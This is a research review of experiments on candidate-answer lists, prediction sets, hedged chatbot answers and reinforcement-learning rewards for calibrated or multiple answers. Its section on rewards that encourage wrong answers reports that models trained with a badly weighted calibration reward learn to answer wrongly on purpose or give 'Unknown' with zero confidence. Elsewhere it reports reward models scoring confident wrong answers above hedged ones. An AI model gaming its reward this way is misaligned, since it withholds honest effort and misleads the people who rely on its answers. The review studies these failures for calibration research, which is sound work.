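A designer who knows which answers a person tends to confuse can sometimes make a shortlist that works better than any list of the most probable answers. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* with an example that has three possible answers. Suppose the answers are diseases A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a doctor must choose one from a list. The doctor sometimes mistakes B or C for A but never confuses B with C. When the patient has A, the doctor can't recognize it and picks at random from the list.

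| List | Chance of a right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| A | 0.40 |
| A or B | 0.41 |
| A, B or C | 0.49 |
| B or C | 0.60 |

The best list leaves out the most probable disease. Given the list "B or C", the doctor correctly diagnoses every patient who has B or C and misdiagnoses every patient who has A. Conformal methods that rank answers by probability can't produce this list, because they always add A before B. The earlier result that the best list of a given size contains the most probable answers relied on the assumption that every correct list of that size was worth the same. That assumption is false here, because adding A makes B and C harder to recognize.

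De Toni and colleagues also prove that finding the best list, or even getting reliably close to it, is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their method starts with an empty list and keeps adding the answer that most improves the person's expected accuracy. They tested it on simulated people whose mistakes followed the pattern of real people's mistakes on distorted photographs. On the most distorted photographs, accuracy was 87.4% with their lists, 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 60.3% without help.

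The gain over conformal sets is small, and real people may not make mistakes exactly as the method assumes. A hospital would also struggle to justify a list that deliberately left out the most likely disease, since every patient who had it would get the wrong diagnosis.

### Whether a coverage guarantee helps someone decide

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that people can't tell from a coverage guarantee what to do in the case at hand. One reason is that coverage is an average over many cases, so a doctor who sees a set of diagnoses with 95% coverage may wrongly assume that this patient's diagnosis has a 95% chance of being in it. Researchers make the same mistake with ordinary confidence intervals.

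The set also doesn't show which of its members are more likely. Suppose diseases A, B and C normally account for 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of cases, and a 95% set contains B and C. A doctor who keeps the usual ratio between B and C would give them probabilities of about 63% and 32%, with 5% left for A, while a doctor who treats them as equally likely would give them 50% each. The coverage guarantee doesn't show that either doctor is right.

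Calibrated probabilities are easier to use. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who examines a photograph of a patient's skin and must consider both psoriasis and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Suppose treating the patient for psoriasis loses nothing if the patient has psoriasis and 100 points if it's melanoma, while referring the patient to a specialist loses 5 points either way. The doctor should refer the patient if the probability of melanoma is above 5%. However, calibrating the probabilities of many possible answers takes a very large amount of data. Calibrated probabilities also leave out anything the doctor knows about the patient that the model doesn't.

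Hullman and colleagues discuss one situation in which a set is enough. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that a simple rule is best for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants to limit the worst losses. The person works out the largest loss each action could lead to if the correct answer is in the set, then takes the action for which this loss is smallest. If the set contains psoriasis and melanoma, and treating for psoriasis could lose 100 points while a referral could lose at most 5, the doctor should refer the patient.

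This is a good reason to use sets when people must avoid bad outcomes, and Hullman and colleagues agree that this caution may be reasonable in medicine. But the rule ignores probabilities. Following it would mean referring the patient even if melanoma had a probability of only 2%, although treating for psoriasis would then lose 2 points on average. The rule also protects only against outcomes in the set. If a 90% set left out melanoma at a probability of 8%, following the rule would mean treating the patient for psoriasis, which would lose 8 points on average, compared with 5 for a referral.

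The experiments offer some support for showing probabilities. On easy distorted photographs, the conformal sets and the ten-answer lists always contained the right label. People did better with the ten-answer lists, even though many of the conformal sets were shorter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities shown with the ten answers may have helped.

Shortlists with equal coverage can still help some groups of people more than others. In the experiments in *Beyond Procedure* (2026), methods that gave every group the same coverage produced lists of very different lengths for different groups. Larger differences in length went with larger disparities between groups in the final decisions. An earlier experiment with people found the same pattern.

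### Doctors who see a list of diagnoses

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot's lists of possible diagnoses in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*. They gave 20 experienced doctors 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two doctors read each case, and each wrote a ranked list of three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet search and other references, while the other could also chat with AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The suggested opening question was a request for the ten most likely diagnoses, with reasons.

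| Who made the list | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list | Right diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

Doctors who used AMIE included the right diagnosis more often than doctors who used search, but ranked it first only slightly more often. AMIE helped them think of more possibilities but did little to help them choose. The AMIE group's lists were also a little longer (7.6 diagnoses on average, compared with 6.9), which may partly explain why they included the right diagnosis more often. Both groups took about seven minutes to revise their lists.

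A longer list can still help, because a doctor who has thought of the right diagnosis can order a test for it. The experiment didn't include that step. Its cases were also diagnostic puzzles, with far more detail than a doctor has when a patient first arrives.

AMIE did better alone than the doctors did with its help. In two of the tasks by Cresswell and colleagues, the models also did better alone than people did with their help. Interviews suggested that the doctors stuck too closely to the lists they had written before using AMIE. The doctors also said that AMIE should show when it was unsure, since this would have affected how much they trusted its suggestions.

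AMIE was based on PaLM 2, a model from 2023, and current models would probably make better lists. But the pattern has partly persisted. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* reported in 2026 that GPT-5.1 tended to list the right diagnosis among the alternatives rather than as the main one.

A more recent trial, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), had 46 doctors each answer 16 questions with help from a language model. The invitations didn't mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The help made the doctors more accurate overall but also led them to rely on the model when they shouldn't have. The trial didn't test lists of candidate answers, so we don't know whether a list would have reduced this problem.

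### How far the results apply to chatbots

People who label photographs can compare each candidate with what they see, but someone who asks a chatbot about abdominal pain usually can't tell appendicitis from a kidney stone. A list may not help that person choose better. The results should apply best to other questions where the reader can check the candidates, as a programmer can by trying possible fixes, or already knows something the model doesn't.

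Most of these experiments also used a fixed set of possible answers, whereas with open questions the right answer may not be among the model's samples. Unlike the strict version in the study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, a chatbot can't require people to choose from its list. For open questions, requiring this would be a bad idea if the list often left out the right answer.

Participants in the labeling experiments also had more chance to learn how to use the lists. Cresswell and colleagues trained people on 20 examples and showed them the right answer after every question. Chatbot users seldom find out so quickly whether an answer was right, so they may not learn how a list's length relates to the assistant's confidence. The assistant may have to state its confidence explicitly.

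Testing lists on simulated users wouldn't settle these questions. In *Beyond Procedure*, language models chose from the candidate set more often than people who had seen the same kinds of set. In early tests, this tendency was stronger in more capable models. A simulated user could therefore make a list look more helpful than it would be to a person, at least when the list usually contains the right answer.

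## Experiments on hedged, confident and multiple chatbot answers

A chatbot can signal doubt by opening with "I'm not sure, but..." or by giving a second answer that conflicts with the first. Researchers who test such replies measure whether people like the answer and want to use the system, how much they trust it, and how often they reach the right answer. These three outcomes often diverge.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

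Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023, and half of them were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers hedged a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."), so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

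| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, and almost all of the gain came from questions the system got wrong. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which may have been due to chance. People without AI answers still did best on the questions the system got wrong, so the hedges reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it.

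The two kinds of hedge may have different effects because people explain them differently. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed the question or conflicting sources (52%, compared with 41%). Those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI system's own limits (21%, compared with 7%).

First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with the answers that had no hedge. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the first-person group got the question right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the group with impersonal hedges and the group with no hedges. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison before collecting the data, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in accuracy.

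### When a hedge makes people reject right answers

In the group with impersonal hedges, people were right more often when the system hedged a wrong answer (48%, compared with 33%) but less often when it hedged a right one (83%, compared with 95%). With first-person hedges, the gain was 8 points and the loss was 3 or 4.

These figures give a rough idea of how often hedged answers must be wrong for hedging to help. If a share w of them is wrong, an impersonal hedge changes accuracy by

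15.2 × w − 11.7 × (1 − w)

percentage points, which is positive when w is above about 0.43. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 0.3. Both estimates come from only eight questions. But they suggest that an assistant that is right 90% of the time shouldn't hedge every answer. If people kept reacting in the same way, doing so would lower their accuracy by about 2 points with first-person hedges and 9 with impersonal ones.

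Language models hedge more selectively than that. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and their unhedged answers 40%. By the estimates above, those hedges would help more than they hurt. The larger problem was that the models hedged too seldom, leaving 75% of their wrong answers unhedged. When a question didn't specify what it referred to, the models also rarely admitted they were guessing. Only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first.

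*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared ideal hedges with realistic ones. Hedging exactly the turns where the AI system was wrong reduced people's acceptance of its errors from 59% to 34%, with no clear change on the turns where it was right. When the system's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 29 of the 42 hedges fell on errors. Acceptance then fell by 16 points on those errors and by 18 points on correct turns. Either drop could have been due to chance, but there was no sign that these hedges helped people tell when the system was right.

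### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

People need to know how far to trust each answer, but they can learn little about this from a model's usual wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. People generally overestimated this chance when they read the models' usual explanations. They rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own token probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

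In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and varied in length. People adjusted their estimates to the wording, as they should. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with a single sentence that gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

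Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, to estimate what would happen if it always did. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, nobody in the experiment used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions also got no more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no better one. A list of candidates would offer alternatives, but this experiment didn't test one.

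More detailed displays of uncertainty don't necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a percentage for the whole answer, percentages for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the uncertain words.

Shading the words made people agree with the AI system more often (73%, compared with 67%). Percentages for each step made them check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the percentages. None of the displays raised accuracy, which was 62% to 65% with them and 66% without. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because models' confidence estimates tend to be too high. If so, adding probabilities to a list of candidate answers may not help readers until they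 are better calibrated.

### Two or three answers at once

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly compared a list of candidate answers with one confident answer in a chat. In the closest experiment, *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), 252 people read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany, but they were otherwise closely matched. Participants, who couldn't look anything up, then answered three questions about what they had read, including which country had the most laureates.

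When the passages disagreed, people rated the AI system as less capable, but their comprehension scores were about the same as when the passages agreed. Disagreement meant that some passages were wrong, and after adjusting for this and for the passages' order, Lee and colleagues found that disagreement improved comprehension. They also resampled their data to estimate the results for AI systems that are right between 50% and 98% of the time.

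| Result | One passage | Two passages | Three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 36 | 72 | 144 |
| Rated ability of the AI system | Highest | Lower, but less so for more accurate systems | Lower at all levels of accuracy |
| Effect of disagreement on comprehension | – | Positive | No clear effect |
| Estimated comprehension, compared with one passage | – | Higher | Lower, except when the system is almost always right |

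Readers of three passages often went with the majority, while readers of two conflicting passages had no majority to follow and had to compare them. Following the majority can be a reasonable strategy, since if each passage is independently right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that people given three passages skimmed them because there was so much to read. A list of three short answers would take far less reading, so people might not skim it.

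Participants had also answered the main question before reading anything, and they were less likely to change their answer when only some of the passages contradicted it. When every passage contradicted their answer, 54 of 57 people switched, compared with 38 of 54 when two of three passages did.

Disagreement among the passages made people stick to their first answer more often, whether or not it was right. Among people who started with the right answer, 18 of 19 gave it up when every passage was wrong, but only 11 of 16 did when one of the three was right. Among people who started with the wrong answer, 36 of 38 corrected it when every passage was right, but only 27 of 38 did when one of the three was wrong.

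Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. That threshold is speculative, because the experiment used long passages and only one question. They also suggest grouping many samples by answer and showing the two most common answers, each with its share of the samples. That would be much closer to a candidate set, but they didn't test it.

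### Explanations, sources and opposing reasons

A single answer can also give readers reasons to doubt it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions. Half of the AI answers were again wrong. The AI answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows the share of people whose final answer was correct.

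| AI answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. By these figures, sources alone work best if the AI system is right less than about 57% of the time, while a more accurate system should give both sources and explanations. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links a chatbot gives.

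Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People were right 30% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, so part of the difference may come from the three questions involved.

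*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that explanations written by a language model helped people check AI-generated answers against a document faster, but made them less accurate and too reliant on the AI system. Relevant passages from the document also sped people up, without lowering the quality of their judgments.

An assistant could instead argue both for and against its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult math, physics and chemistry problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each condition had 25 participants, all high school graduates who mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

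| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasons for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw reasons on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their own figures the full reasoning did so equally well. They report no significance tests, and with about 200 judgments per condition, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Unlike a list of candidate answers, reasons against an answer don't give the reader another answer to consider.

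### Hiding doubtful details

A chatbot can also leave out the parts of an answer that are probably wrong, or make them less specific. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested both options on 148 employees of their company, using AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. For example, the vaguer version changed "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". Other groups saw the original text with no highlights, with the doubtful parts highlighted, or with the reliable parts highlighted. Participants then judged whether statements about the person were correct, and could open a link to the Wikipedia article.

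People judged 90% of the statements correctly with the vaguer text, 86% with the doubtful parts removed, 78% with the unmarked text and 66% with the doubtful parts highlighted. The two versions that hid errors did clearly better than the highlighted text, but their advantage over the unmarked text could have been due to chance. People also trusted them more, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.2 for the unmarked text.

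However, human annotators had already identified the errors, so these versions hid only the details that were wrong. A real assistant would miss some errors and hide some true facts. The extra trust could then do harm, because readers would have less reason to check for the errors that remained.

### Preference, trust and accuracy

People may like an answer that doesn't help them get the question right. In a 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well each answer was justified. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.5 for right answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants rated one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI system reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for two-sided ones. But they accepted wrong answers most often when they saw only one side.

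In the 2024 experiment on hedges, first-person hedges made people right more often but less willing to use the system (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without hedges). Their belief in its trustworthiness stayed at about 3.9. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce willingness to use the system, but they also didn't clearly improve accuracy. If a company chose between the two by asking users which system they would rather use, it would probably pick the impersonal hedges.

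People's trust in an AI system is also a poor predictor of how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched the claims in an AI system's answers about research papers with supporting evidence. People trusted the language model less when they used the interface, but didn't rely on its answers significantly less. Whether more trust is better depends on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were more accurate when its answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

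### Why preference ratings favor confident answers

Developers who train chat models by reinforcement learning often use people's preferences to score the replies. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The reward model then scores the chat model's replies based on those predictions.

A hedge or a second candidate mostly helps when the first answer is wrong. A rater who can't tell whether that answer is wrong sees only a less decisive reply. Even a slight dislike of hedges can then have a large effect on training. Suppose raters prefer the unhedged version of a reply in 55 out of 100 pairs, whatever the question. A model trained only to maximize predicted preference would learn to drop the hedge every time, because the unhedged version always has the higher predicted score.

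*Relying on the Unreliable* found signs of such a bias in 2024. In its preference data, raters tended to reject hedged replies, though they didn't favor emphatic wording such as "I'm certain". A reward model gave its highest scores to plain statements. Chat models trained on preferences used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while models without this training did the opposite.

Newer reward models still have this bias. Every model tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. The researchers' correction reduced the bias. The corrected models scored direct wording higher on questions where they could already distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and hedged wording higher where they couldn't.

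Preference ratings may not penalize lists as much as hedges. Readers in Lee and colleagues' experiment saw the AI system as less capable when its passages conflicted, but people in one of the shortlist studies rated lists as more useful than single answers. Developers could reduce the bias in either case by telling raters the right answer before they compare replies. Raters could then give credit for a hedge on a wrong answer, or for a list that contains the right one.

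## Training a model to produce several answers with probabilities

Human preferences push a model toward a single answer, and so does the usual reward of 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because a model scores highest by always giving the most likely answer.

### How training removes the second answer

Suppose that 60% of patients with certain symptoms have appendicitis and 40% have a kidney stone, and that nothing in their messages shows which. If a model in training answers "appendicitis" with probability x, its average reward is

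0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

which is highest when x is 1.

A common training method called GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. When x is 0.6, which matches the true odds, the average reward is 0.52. Over many patients, "appendicitis" earns an average reward of 0.60 and becomes more likely, while "kidney stone" earns 0.40 and becomes less likely. The same happens at every value of x between 0 and 1, so the model gradually stops answering "kidney stone."

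*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) describes a similar case in which the usual method gives the right answer to 70% of problems, but a subtle condition changes the answer to the other 30%. If the model gives the usual answer 70% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time, a majority vote over its samples is as accurate as always giving the usual answer. Because the model still sometimes gives the other answer, later training can teach it which problems need that answer. The paper therefore recommends rewards, known as strictly proper scoring rules, that are highest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

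### Rewarding an accurate probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied a proper scoring rule to the confidence that a model states. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give one answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. For the diagnosis of appendicitis, which is right 60% of the time, the rewards are:

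| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The remaining term, p², is larger for more probable answers, so the model should say "appendicitis" with a confidence of 0.6, for an average of 0.36, rather than "kidney stone" with a confidence of 0.4, for an average of 0.16. But this answer, like a hedge, doesn't tell the patient that a kidney stone is also possible.

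Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer them. The calibration error was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after ordinary training, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). RLCR also clearly improved calibration on six other sets of questions, but the error was still large, at 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 for the untrained model. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers when sampled repeatedly.

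Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to discuss its doubts before stating a confidence, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip that discussion, the error was 0.09, and the model used less than half as many tokens.

### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

A badly designed calibration reward can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated. Under RLCR, such an answer earns 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, so the attempt is always at least as good. If the designer doubles the weight of the Brier score, the honest attempt averages 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. With a logarithmic penalty instead, the average is negative when p is below about 0.65,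 so a model that is 60% confident in a diagnosis of appendicitis would earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

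| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Right answers and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Right answers and double Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Right answers and logarithmic penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

As the algebra implies, the relative losses were largest on hard questions, where an honest attempt is least likely to be right. Doubling the Brier score reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of difficult math problems but did little harm on an easier set. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

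Tan and colleagues also describe safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The models' errors generally shifted in the intended direction. These experiments used small models that gave one answer at a time, and Tan and colleagues leave assigning probabilities to several answers for later work.

### Rewarding a list of answers

Multi-Answer RL, a method from Puri and colleagues, extends both kinds of training to lists of answers. They prompt the model to reason about several possibilities and then give exactly K distinct answers in one reply. The simplest reward is the number of correct answers on the list.

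The patient has appendicitis with probability 0.6, a urinary stone with probability 0.3 and Crohn's disease with probability 0.1. When K is 2, naming the first two earns an average reward of 0.9, while naming appendicitis and Crohn's disease earns 0.7, so training favors the two most probable diagnoses. Naming appendicitis twice would earn 1.2 on average, so the method cancels the whole reward if any two answers are the same.

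In the second version, the model also states a confidence for each answer, and the reward subtracts the average Brier score:

number of correct answers − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the confidence stated for answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. With honest confidences of 0.6 and 0.3, the expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.21, so the expected reward for the patient's two diagnoses is 0.9 − 0.225 = 0.675. Each answer's Brier score has a weight of 1/K, within the range safe for single answers.

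When only one answer can be correct, the first reward is 1 if that answer is anywhere on the list and 0 otherwise. When K is also 1, this is the ordinary correctness score, and the second reward is RLCR.

### What training on lists achieved

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K set to 3 and tested it on three datasets. DDXPlus describes patients and lists the acceptable diagnoses for each. A modified version of HotpotQA has one right answer per question but leaves out one or both of the passages needed to find it. MBPP has short programming tasks with tests to check the code.

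The paper defines its main measure as the share of answers in a set that are correct, but its results give the average number of correct answers. On MBPP this reaches 1.38, which is impossible for a share. The table below covers the versions trained without confidences and shows the average number of correct answers per set of three. A value of 0.62 therefore means an average of 0.62 correct answers per set, not that 62% of answers are correct.

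| Test | Method | Correct answers per set | First answer right | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single-answer model, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| DDXPlus | Single-answer model, prompted for a list | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| DDXPlus | Trained on lists | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| HotpotQA | Single-answer model, sampled three times | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| HotpotQA | Single-answer model, prompted for a list | 0.23 | 17% | 551 |
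| HotpotQA | Trained on lists | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| MBPP | Single-answer model, sampled three times | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| MBPP | Single-answer model, prompted for a list | 0.95 | 35% | 695 |
| MBPP | Trained on lists | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

(For repeated sampling, "first answer" means one of the three samples chosen at random.)

Training on lists gave the most correct answers on all three tests. It also gave more varied answers. Out of 30 answers per question, the list model produced about eight different ones on average, compared with about four for the single-answer model.

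Sampling three times uses many tokens because the model repeats much of the same reasoning each time. On DDXPlus and HotpotQA, prompting for a list saved nearly as many tokens as training did. Training itself made the replies much shorter only on MBPP.

The sizes of these gains are less certain than their direction. On HotpotQA, three samples reportedly contained 0.17 correct answers, but one picked at random was right 19% of the time. Both figures can't be right if they are averages over the same sets, so the measure may not mean the same thing in every row. In a separate test on DDXPlus, what appears to be the share of correct answers fell from 0.78 to 0.62 as lists grew from two answers to five. At three answers it was 0.68, which would mean about two correct answers per set instead of 0.79.

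The definitions of "correct" and "different" answers also matter. For one patient who is coughing up blood, DDXPlus accepts nine diagnoses, including pneumonia, acid reflux and angina, so a diagnosis can count as correct even if the patient doesn't have that disease. On MBPP, two programs count as different if their code has a different structure, even if they use the same method. In one printed example, two of the model's three programs convert both numbers to text and compare their lengths.

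### The cost to the first answer

On DDXPlus, the first answer was right 50% of the time after single-answer training and 42% after training on lists. In the versions with confidences, the figures were 55% and 43%. Someone who reads only the first diagnosis would be worse off with a model trained on lists. Prompting the single-answer model for a list caused the same drop to 42%, so the drop seems to come from listing answers, and training on lists didn't reverse it.

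One likely reason is that the reward ignores order. A list gets the same reward whether the right answer is first or third, although Puri and colleagues observed that the model usually put its most likely answer first. MBPP was an exception, since the first program was right more often after training on lists. But the single-answer model did poorly there. Even the untrained model did better when prompted for a list, and its first program was right 34% of the time.

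A designer could reward the list of answers and the final answer separately. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) does this for math and science problems. Its method rewards a set of candidate solutions if at least one is right. The same model then reads the candidates and writes a final solution, which earns its own reward if it is right. A designer could also train the model on ranked lists, with rewards designed for that format, as *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (2025) did for medical questions.

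### Probabilities that add up to one

On DDXPlus, training the list model with the Brier score reduced the calibration error of its first answer from 0.16 to 0.01, about the same as for single-answer RLCR (0.02). On MBPP, it reduced this error from 0.54 to 0.37, and the model was still badly overconfident.

On HotpotQA, the error for the first answer was 0.31 after training on lists with confidences, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The error for the whole list was 0.44, barely below the 0.47 without the calibration reward. Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's strong tendency to make its three probabilities add up to one. That total leaves no chance that the right answer is missing from the list, but fewer than 30% of the model's lists contained the right answer.

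The rules don't require the probabilities to add up to one. For questions with a single right answer, the method cancels the reward only if the total is above one. But reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already tries. Training samples 32 replies per question, and if the probabilities add up to one in all of them, there is no reply with a lower total to reward more highly. The totals don't always reach one, though. The right answer was on about 27% of lists, so an error of 0.44 means that the totals averaged at most about 0.71.

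A designer could change this tendency before reinforcement learning begins. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for single answers by fine-tuning the model on examples with more realistic confidences. Each target confidence combines the model's accuracy over several attempts at the question with whether the particular answer was correct. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the method balances the examples so that plenty have values in between.

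Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, asked models for a probability distribution over all the possible answers. For open questions, they added the option "None of the above" to cover any probability not given to the listed answers. The probabilities should then add up to one, and a model with low confidence in all its candidates can put most of the probability on "None of the above".

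They compared this with asking for one answer and its confidence, and with asking for two guesses and a probability for each. The table shows the calibration error of the top answer on HotpotQA questions, this time without any passages to read.

| Model | One answer | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
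| Qwen3-4B, trained with the RLCR reward | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Considering alternatives evidently makes a model less overconfident about its top answer. After training, the advantage was small on HotpotQA itself but larger when the researchers tested the same models on medical cases (an error of 0.16 with several answers and 0.45 with one). Accuracy was about the same with all three formats.

The full distribution used the most tokens and didn't always help. On fairly easy medical exam questions, it raised DeepSeek-V3's calibration error from 0.03 to 0.10. On olympiad problems, mostly in math, it reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67%, perhaps because a step-by-step solution leads to one result and suggests few alternatives. Training raised accuracy to 74%.

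Wang and colleagues used a reward that scores only the top answer's probability. The other probabilities only have to bring the total to one, so the reward doesn't measure whether the second answer should get 0.3 or 0.1. Multi-Answer RL scores every probability on the list, so it is the more direct way to train a model whose alternatives a reader will use.

### Getting several answers without training

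Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, prompt a model for several responses and the probability of each, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They attribute much of the loss of variety in chat models to raters who prefer familiar-sounding text. In 6,874 pairs of replies rated equally correct, raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful.

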